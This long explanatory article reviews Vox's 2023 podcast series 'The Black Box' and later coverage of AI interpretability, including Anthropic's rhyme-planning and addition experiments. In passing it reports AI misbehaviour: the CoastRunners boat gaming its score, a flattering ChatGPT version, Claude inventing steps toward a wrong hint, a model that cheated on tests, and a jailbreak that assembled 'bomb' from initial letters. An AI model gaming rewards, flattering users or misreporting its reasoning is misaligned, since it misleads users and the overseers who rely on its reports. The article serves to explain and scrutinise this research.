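# Byrd Pinkerton and Vox's "The Black Box": how a podcast explained the effort to understand AI

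## Pinkerton's part in Vox's AI reporting, and what interpretability is

*Unexplainable* is a podcast from the American news site Vox about unanswered questions in science, and Byrd Pinkerton is one of its reporters. In July 2023 the show released "The Black Box", two episodes about a gap in the science of artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers can build a system like ChatGPT and still be unable to explain how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability is the research that tries to explain this. Noam Hassenfeld, the show's co-creator, made most of the series, and Pinkerton had a small part in it.

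### Who made what

An early description of Vox's *Unexplainable* lists Hassenfeld as the host and Pinkerton, Meradith Hoddinott and Mandy Nguyen as the reporters. A 2026 listing names Pinkerton as one of four hosts. In the show's *Real-life zombies* (2025), Pinkerton interviewed the science writer Mindy Weisberger about parasites that take over the behaviour of insects. Hassenfeld also composes the show's music and was a founding reporter and producer of Vox's news podcast *Today, Explained*, according to the Aspen Ideas speaker profile *Noam Hassenfeld*.

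The two episodes of "The Black Box" came out on 12 and 19 July 2023. Hassenfeld reported, produced and narrated them and wrote the music. That month Vox also published a shortened text of one of the interviews. *Today, Explained* later reran both episodes, the first on 1 September 2023. In the notes to that first rerun, *We don't know how AI works…* (Hassenfeld, 2023), Vox lists Brian Resnick and Katherine Wells as the editors, "with help from" Pinkerton and Hoddinott.

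Pinkerton has no such credit for the second episode, either in the rerun's notes or in the original, Hassenfeld's *The Black Box* (2023). At the end of the original, Hassenfeld thanks Resnick and Wells for editing and Hoddinott for helping them. Pinkerton's name comes up a few seconds later, but in a joke about an octopus hospital and a prophecy that only a bird can save the species.

Pinkerton is credited with helping to edit one of the two episodes. On a narrative podcast, an editor typically listens to drafts or reads scripts and tells the reporter where the story drags, where a listener will get lost, and which claims need more support. Some editors rewrite lines, while others give only one round of notes. "Help" could mean any of this, and the credit doesn't specify which. It is decent evidence that Pinkerton worked on the episode before it aired, but no evidence that Pinkerton chose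 any of its comparisons or agrees with its conclusions. The missing credit on the second episode is no evidence of disagreement either, and the likeliest explanation is that Pinkerton was busy. The words and choices in "The Black Box" are Hassenfeld's, apart from those of the people Hassenfeld interviewed.

Vox returned to AI in 2025 with *Good Robot*, a four-episode *Unexplainable* series about the people shaping the technology, which TED also shared with its own podcast audience. No AI episode reported by Pinkerton has been found, and judging by their descriptions, none of the *Unexplainable* episodes released from mid-November 2025 to early June 2026 is about AI. The closest is "Diary of a teenage brain, part 2", released on 10 December 2025, which Pinkerton hosted and produced. It is about how growing brains form connections and then prune the ones they do not use. One guest was Saket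 Navlakha of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. The podcast-analysis service StationLM, on its *Bird Pinkerton* page, tags the episode with "neural network efficiency" and algorithms that imitate biology, but the episode's subject is still the brain. Artificial neural networks take their name and a loose idea of linked units from the brain, but they get their connections in a different way.

### How training sets a network's numbers

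A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. The network's basic unit is the neuron, which is much simpler than the word suggests. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes on the total. In many designs it passes on zero whenever the total is negative:

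output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

With inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −0.3, and a constant of 0.1, the neuron's output is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. Other neurons then take this output as an input. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of many layers of this kind of arithmetic, plus some machinery for passing information between words.

At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Sam Bowman, a New York University professor who was also a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, explains what happens next in *Even the scientists who build AI can't tell you how it works* (Hassenfeld, 2023), the text version of the podcast interview. Engineers feed the network text from the web one word at a time. After each word, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, perhaps 20 percent to "the" and 20 percent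 to "of". The real next word is already in the text, so a computer can score the guess.

The network is usually scored by a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word. If the right word was "the" and the network gave it 20 percent, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At 30 percent, it would have been about 1.20. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to lower the penalty, moves each one a tiny step that way, and repeats the process with the next piece of text. Bowman estimated that the whole process takes months of work and millions of dollars' worth of computer time.

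Bowman calls the result "a really fancy autocomplete tool". To turn it into an assistant, developers add reinforcement learning. Test users chat with the system and vote its responses up or down, and further training makes whole responses like the popular ones more probable. Developers now also do a great deal of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where software can check the answers instead of people. The engineers choose the network's layout, the text and the scoring rule, but not the weights, and no step in the procedure assigns a meaning to any weight.

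### Why reading the numbers does not explain an answer

The network's developers have every weight on file, and they can rerun the calculation behind an answer and print out each intermediate result. But they can't readily put those numbers into words. Bowman contrasted this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, where an engineer can point to a stretch of code and explain in a few sentences that it works out what happens seven moves ahead. For a neural network, he told Hassenfeld, "there's no concise explanation" of that kind.

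Popular accounts often confuse a neural network's weights with its activations. The weights, which Bowman numbered in the hundreds of billions, stay fixed after training. The activations are the neurons' outputs, and they change with every word the network processes. Bowman was describing activations when he said that somebody looking inside ChatGPT would see "millions of numbers flipping around."

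Neither set explains much by itself. A weight of 0.7 between two neurons, for example, means that the first pushes the second upward fairly strongly. But this isn't informative without knowing what a high output from the first neuron stands for, and that depends on the neurons that feed it, which are just as hard to interpret. Size makes the problem worse. Reading a hundred billion weights at one per second, without sleeping, would take more than 3,000 years.

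Bowman defined interpretability for Hassenfeld as the goal of looking inside a system and saying, clearly and with high confidence, what it is doing and why. He said researchers can try to build networks in which every part has a meaning from the outset, or they can take an ordinary network after training and look for ways to map its numbers onto ideas that people understand. Mechanistic interpretability takes the second approach, studying a network's internal parts and how they work together. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) reports that some of its methods borrow from neuroscience. Unlike brain scientists, however, researchers studying a network can record every neuron at once, change any of them, and run the same sentence again.

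### Neurons, features and superposition

An obvious way to start is to study one neuron at a time. Researchers feed the network a lot of text, note which passages raise a given neuron's output, and look for what those passages have in common. Sometimes the passages are all about one thing, but often they aren't. A neuron might give a high output for text about tennis and also for text about ocean tides, and even close reading turns up no idea that the two sets of passages share.

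Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for recognisable concepts. One feature may involve several neurons. A made-up network with two neurons and three concepts can show how this could work.

| What the text is about | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 1 | 0 |
| Baking | 0 | 1 |
| Tides | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tennis and baking together | 1 | 1 |

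Neuron A responds to both tennis and tides, so a researcher who looks only at neuron A can't tell which one it is responding to. But tennis, baking and tides each have a different pattern across neurons A and B. A neuron in the next layer can pick out tides by adding the two outputs, subtracting 1.2 and replacing any negative result with zero. Tennis or baking alone gives 1 − 1.2, which becomes zero, while tides gives 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2.

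This is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. The drawback appears in the last row of the table, where a text is about both tennis and baking. The tide detector computes 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, a false alarm stronger than the real signal. Such errors matter little if the two concepts rarely appear together, and most pairs rarely do, because language involves an enormous number of concepts and nearly all of them are absent from any given sentence. Training that rewards good prediction could then favour storing more concepts despite occasional mix-ups. Researchers still dispute how far real networks do this.

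### Separating the mixture

If superposition is right, the practical problem is to recover the patterns without knowing beforehand what they are. The researcher has only a long record of paired outputs for A and B, not the table above.

The best-known tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder, which became prominent only after "The Black Box" had aired. It is a second, smaller neural network that researchers train on the recorded activity of the first. One half of it, the encoder, turns each snapshot of activity into a longer list of numbers, with one entry for each candidate feature. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original snapshot from that list. Each feature has a fixed pattern of neuron activity in the decoder, and the rebuilt snapshot is the sum of those patterns, each multiplied by its entry in the list. In a common version, training minimises

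(rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the entries in the list)

where λ is a number that the researcher picks. Because of the first term, the list has to keep the information in the snapshot. The second term puts a price on every active feature, so most entries end up at zero, which is what "sparse" means here. (Researchers also hold each feature's pattern to a standard length. Otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the price by making the patterns huge and the entries tiny.)

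Suppose the two neurons in the example both read 0.7. The autoencoder could rebuild that snapshot perfectly with tennis at 0.7 and baking at 0.7, for a total of 1.4. Tides at 1 would rebuild it just as well, and the penalty would be smaller because the total is only 1. Over a long record with many passages about tides, the autoencoder does better if it gives tides a feature of its own, even though no neuron in the network is devoted to tides.

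It gets the last row of the table wrong, though. When both neurons read 1 because the text is about tennis and baking, the method still picks tides, because that explanation needs a total activity of only about 1.4, while tennis and baking at 1 each need 2. The method assumes that the explanation with the least activity is the true one, which can be false when concepts regularly appear together.

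The autoencoder outputs a numbered list of features without names, so a person or, increasingly, another AI model has to read the passages that activate feature 2,041, for example, and decide that it is about tides. That label is a guess, and a reader who sees only the strongest examples can easily make the feature seem simpler than it is. Researchers can test the label better by turning the feature up or down inside the original network and checking whether the network's answers change as the label predicts. If turning up "tides" makes the network write about the moon and harbours, that is some evidence for the label.

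## How the two 2023 episodes explain AI

In "The Black Box", Hassenfeld explains AI through interviews, archive clips and two games. Go comes up in both episodes, and Hassenfeld builds most of the second around CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The tools for separating features came too late for the podcast, which was made in July 2023.

### What Bowman could not explain

The guests on the first episode include Sam Bowman and Vox reporter Kelsey Piper. Bowman makes the boldest claim. In Hassenfeld's text version of the interview, he mentions the numbers flipping around inside ChatGPT, then says "we just have no idea what any of it means." ArnoldIT's *When Wizards Flail* (2023), a grumpy blog post about the interview, quotes a similar line: "We built it, we trained it, but we don't know what it's doing."

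Bowman's reason is that researchers lack "the concepts that map onto these neurons". He also says developers can't steer these systems reliably and can only "kind of nudge them", a problem he considers connected. In the interview, reinforcement learning from users' votes is compared to clipping a tree, which a person can shape without understanding its biology.

The tree is a good comparison, and in one way better than "black box", which wrongly suggests that ChatGPT's weights were hidden from its developers. But a gardener can walk around a tree and see all of it, while a developer sees only ChatGPT's replies to the prompts people have tried.

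Bowman had given much the same message a month earlier as the guest on Pushkin's *The Mystery at the Heart of ChatGPT* (2023). According to its description, nobody really understands what these models can do. Not knowing what a system can do differs slightly from not knowing how it does it, because testers can learn more about its abilities by trying more things, without looking inside. Hassenfeld combines the two at the start of the second episode, saying that experts often don't understand how the systems work "or what they might be able to do."

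Taken literally, "no idea what any of it means" was already too strong in July 2023. Quanta Magazine (2022) had covered research on very small language models, and quoted Connor Leahy of the company Conjecture as saying that a finding from these models carried over to larger ones. Two months before the episodes, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in an older model, GPT-2, based on text that activated it. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's outputs on other text from the explanation alone, and the researchers scored how well the predictions matched the actual outputs. Over 1,000 of about 307,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, scored 0.8 or better, where 1 is a perfect match. So researchers had some idea what a few neurons responded to, but couldn't explain how a model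 produced a whole answer, which is probably what Bowman had in mind.

### AlphaGo as promise and warning

Hassenfeld brings up AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in the first episode and returns to it a week later in *The Black Box*, at first as an example of AI's success. Piper says that a Go-playing AI sometimes comes up with a brilliant move that no master would have thought of. Hassenfeld lists this with other successes, such as Google's prediction of almost all known protein structures and the discovery of new stars.

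The same example later serves as a warning. Piper imagines people who get good results from an AI's advice and gradually stop questioning it. When the advice looks strange, they assume the AI has spotted something they missed and follow it anyway. Hassenfeld says something like this already happened with AlphaGo.

In Go, misplaced trust does little harm. The rules define winning exactly, a game lasts a few hours, and the worst outcome is losing. Piper argues that the real world is different. There, a brilliant move can advance the stated goal and also have side effects that nobody is measuring.

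### The boat in the lagoon

Hassenfeld opens the second episode with film villains, including the Entity from the latest *Mission: Impossible*, HAL from *2001*, Ava from *Ex Machina* and the Terminator, then sets them aside. Hassenfeld says that AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to pose major risks, and that "the story of a little boat" keeps a lot of researchers up at night.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the story in a recorded talk at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He was at OpenAI when researchers there set a program to learn the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Nobody told the program how to steer. It ran the race repeatedly, and training favoured whatever raised the score. Amodei expected to come back to a boat that could complete the course. Instead, the boat was circling in a lagoon, on fire and crashing into docks and other boats,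 while its score kept climbing.

Amodei found the reason in the game's scoring. CoastRunners gave points for power-ups, items that a boat collects by hitting them, and none for finishing first. Most power-ups lay along the course, so a boat that raced well would normally score well too. But the lagoon was also full of power-ups, and they reappeared a couple of seconds after a boat hit them. With the right timing, a boat could keep collecting them indefinitely.

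Suppose, as an invented example, that the course has 30 power-ups worth 100 points each, so a perfect race earns 3,000. The lagoon has three, which reappear each time the boat comes round, so every lap there earns 300. The circling boat would match the racing boat's score after ten laps and pass it on the eleventh. A 1,000-point bonus for finishing would only delay this until the fourteenth lap. To make racing score higher than circling, the designers would have to stop the power-ups from reappearing or base the score on something else.

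Amodei says the boat's solution is mathematically fine, because the researchers had asked for the most points. The same behavior in a passenger ferry would be a problem. Hassenfeld introduces the term "alignment problem" for cases where an AI's solution doesn't match its designers' values. He then compares using AI to making a wish with a "super literal genie", and a clip follows about a man who wished to be the richest in the world and died under a mountain of coins.

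The genie analogy illustrates the gap between what people ask for and what they want. But it also brings back a character with a mind, a few minutes after Hassenfeld dismissed the film villains. A genie hears the wish and could, in principle, have understood it, while the CoastRunners program had only a score that didn't measure racing.

### Other boats on fire

Hassenfeld then uses "boat on fire" as shorthand for AI failures that nobody intended. The phrase recurs four times, in passages about AI in the wider world, companies and the military, and in a summary of the argument after the break.

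The first real case is an AI hiring tool that Amazon tried out in 2014. The company trained it on ten years of submitted résumés to find patterns that went with stronger candidates. An analysis showed that the tool favoured men. Reuters reported that a résumé did worse if it contained the word "women's", as in "captain of a women's chess club". Amazon dropped the tool, which, according to Hassenfeld, it had only tested. Hassenfeld says Amazon hadn't accounted for flaws in how it measured success, just as OpenAI hadn't accounted for how the boat game gave out points.

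That parallel works, but the next two examples fit less well. Hassenfeld says that Uber left jaywalkers out of the training data for its self-driving cars, and in 2018 one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There were other causes, including a safety driver who was looking at a phone. Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas, possibly because its training data had too few Black people in it. Avoiding pedestrians and labelling photos correctly are good goals. On Hassenfeld's account, the trouble was that the training examples didn't cover enough of the world, whereas the boat had been given a badly chosen goal.

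The first reason Piper gives for using such systems in important decisions is money. Screening thousands of job applicants by AI is much cheaper than paying people to do it, and a company may accept some failures, like the boats on fire, in return for the savings. The second reason is competition. A firm that sticks with expensive human judgement may lose out to one that doesn't, and armies have the same fear about each other. Hassenfeld mentions a United Nations panel that found in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone may have killed soldiers in Libya without a human ordering it to fire. The third reason is that AI may find solutions that people can't, as with AlphaGo. Hassenfeld says the US Department of Defense was studying how AI could help with battlefield medical triage, which means deciding which of the wounded to treat first.

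These examples work well on radio, and the Amazon case in particular shows how the argument applies to ordinary life as well as to a video game. But by this point the episodes are using one image for bad targets, thin data and reckless use, which each need a different remedy.

### Samuel's remedies

In the last third of the episode, Hassenfeld asks Sigal Samuel, who writes about AI and ethics for Vox, what to do. Samuel says it's "sort of unclear". She puts interpretability first among the things to work on, and the half-hour episode spends about half a minute on it. Hassenfeld calls interpretability a huge challenge. Samuel suggests that the difficulty may be "almost inherent", because these systems are powerful because of their complexity, and more powerful ones will be even harder for a human brain to understand.

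This proves less than it seems to, because a network can be too complicated for anyone to grasp as a whole while particular questions about it still have short answers. An employer who wants to know whether a hiring tool marks women down doesn't need an account of every weight. Samuel allows for this by saying "might" and "almost", but Hassenfeld moves straight on, and a listener could easily conclude that the research is a dead end.

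The next idea is to have AIs watch other AIs and alert people to erratic behaviour. Samuel finds this a bit circular, since people would then need a reason to trust the watcher. That's a fair worry, but a watcher that isn't fully trustworthy can still be useful if it catches some failures that people would otherwise miss.

Samuel has more hope for politics. She points to rules the European Union was then proposing, which would require companies to show that their AI products are safe in high-risk areas. She asks why AI should be held to a lower standard than medicines, which need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hassenfeld replies that the FDA has agreed-upon tests, while AI researchers often learn what a system can do only after its release. If even the experts don't know what a system can do, proving it safe may be impossible.

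The medicine comparison gets too little scrutiny. Regulators approve some drugs on the strength of clinical trials, without anyone knowing exactly how the drugs work. By this comparison, AI lacks an agreed trial more than an explanation of its mechanism. Hassenfeld's other objection is that regulators have a poor record with big technology companies. OpenAI's calls for regulation remind Samuel of Facebook's, which in her cynical reading let the company look cooperative while it kept control of its data and avoided outside auditors.

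Samuel mainly wants the industry to slow down. She rejects the indefinite ban that one researcher had called for in *Time*, because it would give up possible new drugs and economic growth. Developers could instead stop making AI more powerful for a few years, or continue their research but hold back releases. Hassenfeld adds that governments could restrict the supply of computer chips or give more money to university researchers. Samuel is "reasonably optimistic" because countries have held back from human cloning, but she fears that society will wait for a catastrophe before acting, as it did with nuclear weapons.

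None of these political measures requires anyone to understand a neural network's inner workings. They suit most of the failures in the episode, but they are an odd match for the title "The Black Box," which emphasizes that those workings are hidden.

### Who studies the inside of networks

Three of the companies in the series do interpretability research. Bills and Cammarata's team was at OpenAI. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, had set out a research agenda in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He compared neural networks to an alien organism that had landed on Earth and could do remarkable things. Neel Nanda leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Amazon and Uber appear in the second episode only as companies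 whose AI went wrong.

Olah and Nanda aren't in that episode. Its two interviewees, Piper and Samuel, are both Vox journalists, and everyone else is heard in recordings. Amodei runs one of the companies that work on interpretability, but his clip is about a scoring mistake. In a 2025 essay, he explained opacity with a more ordinary example, which would have suited a series called "The Black Box" better than the boat does. A food-delivery app lets a customer leave a tip because a programmer put that in, and generative AI doesn't work that way.

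### A bad target is a different problem from a black box

The boat had a misspecified goal because a program could score well without doing what the designers wanted. Opacity is a different problem, in which people can't explain how a system gets from its input to its output, and a system can easily have only one of the two.

Suppose OpenAI had replaced the neural network with an ordinary program that tries many routes, adds up the points for each, and picks the one with the highest total. Anyone who can read code could follow every line, but given enough time to search, the program would still end up in the lagoon.

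AlphaGo, by contrast, had exactly the target its designers wanted, winning at Go, but people still couldn't readily say why it chose one move over another. Scientific American gives an example with higher stakes, a network that reads mammograms and may rely on signs of cancer that no doctor knows about. Predicting cancer is the right goal, but a patient deciding whether to have surgery would still want to know what the network had based its prediction on.

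Each of the two games in the series illustrates a different problem, but Hassenfeld only hints at this. "The problem here isn't with the AI itself", Hassenfeld says of the boat, but with people's expectations of it. The summary after the break lists unexplained decisions separately from details that engineers forgot. But the episode connects everything with the word "unpredictable", which is easy to hear as "opaque".

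### What a look inside would have added

Looking inside the network would have added very little in the boat's case, since Amodei explained its behaviour by checking what earned points. If a researcher had looked inside before anyone watched the boat, and had found a feature for "power-up ahead" that made the program steer towards it, the feature would have looked fine. A boat that races properly also steers towards power-ups, because they lie along the course. The researcher would have needed to know about the lagoon as well, and anyone who knew about the lagoon could have seen the problem from the scoring alone.

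The bias in Amazon's tool came from its training data, a decade of records from a company that had mostly preferred men. IBM's *What is black box AI?* explains opacity with almost the same situation, in which people can see the résumés that go in and the assessments that come out, but not which factors the model weighed. They can still learn a good deal by testing the model from outside. For example, an auditor can submit the same résumé twice, once with "captain of the women's chess club" and once with "captain of the chess club", and compare the scores. If the first version keeps doing worse, the word "women's" is lowering applicants' scores.

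But an auditor can only test words they already suspect. Even if "women's" were deleted from every résumé, the tool might pick up the same information from the name of a college or a sports team. The number of tests also grows quickly, because a phrase might matter only in combination with others. With 20 suspect phrases, there are 2²⁰ possible versions of a single résumé, or just over a million. A reliable way of reading the model's internal features could reveal a clue that nobody had thought to test, but Amazon would still have to decide what a fair hiring target is.

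The episodes' best reply is that opacity makes failures hard to predict or notice. Hassenfeld says that a system can do what people think they want "in a way that we really don't want", without anyone knowing. Rare failures illustrate this better than the boat, which was visibly on fire. If a chatbot goes badly wrong in one conversation out of 10,000, a company that tests 1,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of seeing a failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). A million conversations with the public would produce about 100 failures. Someone who could read the network might find the cause without first seeing a failure.

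Common failures can also get past testing. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* cites a 2025 version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. It passed testing before release, and users noticed the problem afterward. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial reason to like this example, but the example does connect the two halves of Hassenfeld's series. People often like flattery, so the user votes that Bowman described can work like the power-ups, rewarding something that usually, but not always, goes along with a good answer. That would be a misspecified goal whose effects the testers missed. A monitor on a flattery feature might have caught the problem before release, if researchers had found such a feature and thought to watch it, but an ordinary test for flattery might have caught it too.

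Piper comes closest to the central problem when she briefly remarks that these systems are so "untransparent" that people can't even ask one what the risks of its advice are. In July 2023 anyone could ask ChatGPT that question and get a fluent answer. But the answer would be more text from the same network, and nothing guaranteed that it described the calculation behind the original advice. Changing the score wouldn't show whether it did, because someone would still have to compare the explanation with what the network had computed.

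## How later podcasts and magazines explained the same research

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made that kind of comparison for a simple sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95, and when they asked how, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers traced the calculation and found that the model had used a different method. It combined the output of one group of features, which estimated the sum at about 92, with that of another, which computed that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, to get 95.

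Hassenfeld had few experiments this concrete to draw on in July 2023. Two years later, journalists had several, and Josh Batson, a mathematician on the Anthropic team, was willing to explain them. In Pushkin's *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*, the host Jacob Goldstein says that Claude "lied" about how it did the sum. Batson prefers "confabulated", and the evidence supports his choice. Claude learned to describe addition from text that people had written but had to learn to do it without such instruction, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it could have reported its real method.

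Fortune (2025) also used the word "lying" for a test in which researchers gave Claude a hard maths problem with a wrong hint, and Claude made up steps that led to the hinted answer. The word fits a little better there, but it still implies an intention that nobody measured.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku found a rhyme

Both of Batson's long podcast interviews in 2025 cover an experiment with a rhyming couplet. The team gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected Claude to improvise until the last word and then pick an animal that rhymed, rather than settle on "rabbit" first and write towards it.

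To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built what they call a replacement model, which swaps the neurons in part of the network for 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They built it with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the neurons' output from their input. The researchers could then start from the word "rabbit" and work backwards, drawing a graph of which features had activated which others. Where the replacement model differed from the original, they added an error term that they couldn't interpret.

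The graph led back to the line break after "grab it". There, before Claude wrote any of the second line, features for the rhyming sound switched on features for "rabbit" and "habit". These later helped to produce the final word and also "like" in the middle of the line, apparently because a comparison is a convenient way to end the line with "rabbit".

Because the graph described a substitute model, it was only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it by changing activity inside Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, Claude became likely to end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. Making the same change at any other word had no effect.

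They then tried adding "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time. (One of the successes they print, from a "rabbit" trial, actually ends in "hare", so either the counting was a little loose or somebody chose a poor example.)

Claude still produces one word at a time. The network processes the line break like any other item of text, which produces activations. The attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, can use those activations when the network computes later words. A next-word predictor can therefore prepare for a word it won't output until the end of the line.

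Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, their transcoder may have missed the plan, or there may have been no plan. Across all the kinds of prompt they tried, the method gave satisfying insight about a quarter of the time. They published cases where it worked, and they say even these show only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

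### What listeners didn't hear

Anthropic's popular account of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), left out most of those figures before any interviewer got involved. It covers the "rabbit", "habit" and "green" examples, and it says that the method captures only part of the computation and that people need a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. But it omits the half, the quarter and the 70 percent, and it summarizes the finding by saying that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", which readers could easily take as a rule.

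Batson told the story to Kevin Frazier on the Lawfare podcast in *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), including the couplet, both interventions and his own wrong guess. When he told it to Goldstein two weeks later, he left out the intervention that used the word "green". Goldstein concluded that Claude was "literally thinking a sentence ahead, not a word ahead", and Batson agreed, though he also called the case "one tiny, kind of silly rhyming example". No one in either interview mentions the poems in which the team found no plan.

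That omission is the worst because the experiment supports only the claim that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme, while a listener would conclude that it generally does. Leaving out the one-quarter figure matters less to this claim, since one well-tested case is enough to show that planning can happen, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how much of the model researchers can explain.

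Anthropic and Batson both call the tool a "microscope", which causes a less obvious problem. A microscope enlarges the specimen itself, while Anthropic's tool produces a picture of a partly rebuilt copy of the model. Later experiments on the original model make that picture believable. Batson describes those experiments, the important half of the method, on both podcasts, but listeners never learn that the picture shows a copy.

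Goldstein got more detail from Batson than Frazier did about another experiment. The researchers had tricked Claude into starting to write bomb instructions by having it assemble the word "bomb" from the first letters of other words, and Claude stopped only after it had begun. Batson told Frazier that Anthropic trains its models to cut themselves off in such cases, and Frazier welcomed this as research that directly informed training. Goldstein asked whether the company had released a model trained that way and whether it had worked. Batson replied that they "were already doing some of that" and now meant to do more, so the research had reinforced an existing practice. He did not say how much the training had helped.

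### From a tomato plant to an alien

The other two pieces draw on different people. Quanta Magazine published a short article on interpretability in April 2025. In December, the public radio show Radiolab released *The Alien in the Room*, an hour-long episode about what AI is (Adler, 2025).

| Piece | Main comparisons | Who explains | Experiments described | Limits admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
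| Vox, July 2023 | Tree, boat, genie | Bowman (New York University and Anthropic), Vox journalists | A boat-racing program, seen from outside | Nobody knows what the numbers mean |
| Quanta Magazine, April 2025 | Tomato plant | Researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind | Several kinds, none in detail | Plausible findings often fail on a closer look |
| Frazier and colleagues, May 2025 | Horse, tennis player, microscope | Batson (Anthropic) | Rhyme, addition, bomb trick | Short prompts, a small model |
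| Pushkin, June 2025 | Living organism | Batson (Anthropic) | The same three, and the Golden Gate Bridge | Much is still out of view |
| Adler, December 2025 | Alien, octopus, light bulbs | Academics, a YouTuber, a Go player | A 1980s network learning to talk | Nobody knows which clues a network picks up |

Martin Wattenberg of Harvard uses the tomato plant to make the same point as the clipped tree in Bowman's interview. Quanta Magazine describes in more detail than Vox what happens when researchers interfere with a network. They sometimes find strong evidence that a model stores a fact in one place, then change the fact by editing a different place. Sometimes they switch off one part and other parts take over its function. This makes experiments like the rhyme test harder to interpret. If suppressing a feature changes the output, the feature probably mattered, but if nothing changes, another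 part may have taken over.

Batson's comparison to a horse that stops for reasons its rider can't discover adds little to the comparison to a tree. His tennis example is much more useful. When Serena Williams misses a shot, a commentator may say that she was distracted, while a physical account would trace the miss through her step, her knee and a tired muscle. Batson uses this contrast to distinguish interpretability from explainability, which aims only at an account that makes sense to people. Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 when adding is like the commentator's.

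Batson draws on biology, a field he worked in for seven years, to explain the research to Goldstein. Before they reach the rhyme, Goldstein has him explain features and then a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and kept it switched on. When asked for a recipe, that version of Claude suggested pasta the colour of a Pacific sunset. The example shows the audience what changing a feature can do before Batson describes suppressing "rabbit".

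Batson also uses biology to lower expectations. He says the immune system involves about 2,000 genes and 150 types of cell, and that if something is complicated, "all the good explanations are complicated". Unlike Samuel on Vox, he adds that researchers can answer some important questions without a full explanation. For instance, they can already see whether Claude solved a problem or worked backwards from a hint.

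Simon Adler's Radiolab episode is the closest of the four to "The Black Box" in style, with music, archive tape and a long story about Go. Stephen Cave of the University of Cambridge compares AI to an octopus to show how different an intelligence can be from ours. Adler then imagines a network of light bulbs that recognises a circle, with 100 bulbs in the top layer, ten in the middle and one at the bottom. The bulbs are connected by 100 × 10 + 10 × 1 = 1,010 wires, which stand for the weights. The example works very well on radio, except that Adler mistakenly has the machine work out wire strengths for each drawing separately and average them at the end. Training normally averages the small corrections from a batch of drawings, applies them, and repeats.

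Adler says that nobody knows what the middle bulbs pick up, and that this is what people mean by a black box. That's too pessimistic for a network this small, but Radiolab had no interpretability researcher on the programme to point this out. Each middle bulb has 100 wires coming from a 10-by-10 grid, so anyone could print the strengths of those wires as a 10-by-10 picture and look for curves or empty corners. This doesn't work for most neurons in a network with many layers, because they aren't wired directly to the picture.

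The Go story partly makes up for this. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, lost all five games of a 2015 match against AlphaGo. Fan says that a game normally shows him his opponent's mind, whether bold or patient, even if the two have never spoken. He looked for this in AlphaGo, couldn't find it, and began to doubt his own moves. Hassenfeld used AlphaGo to warn about trust, while Fan describes facing a machine he can't read.

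### Depending on the company that sells the model

Batson speaks for the research on Lawfare and *What's Your Problem?* and in Fortune's report. According to Futurism, he also told MIT Technology Review that the work was "very much a biological type of analysis". He also appears in The New Yorker's *What Is Claude?*, from February 2026. Scientific American quotes his colleague Jack Lindsey, and O'Reilly (2026) interviews another colleague, Emmanuel Ameisen, in *What AI Can Teach Us About Being Human*. All three co-wrote the rhyme study, so a reader could follow the subject for a year and a half and hear mainly from one team.

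Journalists have good reasons to call the researchers, who ran the experiments and know things that outsiders don't. Batson told Goldstein about problems that a company spokesman probably wouldn't have mentioned. He said that one unfinished version of a model would habitually cheat on its tests, and that after a fix, a later version would seem to have a split personality.

Anthropic sells Claude, and its interpretability team benefits if the public believes both that AI is mysterious and that the team is making headway. Frazier said that better interpretability was "only going to accelerate adoption", but didn't treat this as a reason for caution. Batson told him that the field makes about ten years' worth of ordinary scientific progress every nine months to a year, and Frazier didn't ask how anyone would measure that. Goldstein pressed a little, observing that Batson seemed oddly unworried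 for someone at Anthropic. Batson answered partly that his colleagues were geniuses who took the problem seriously, a claim listeners can't check.

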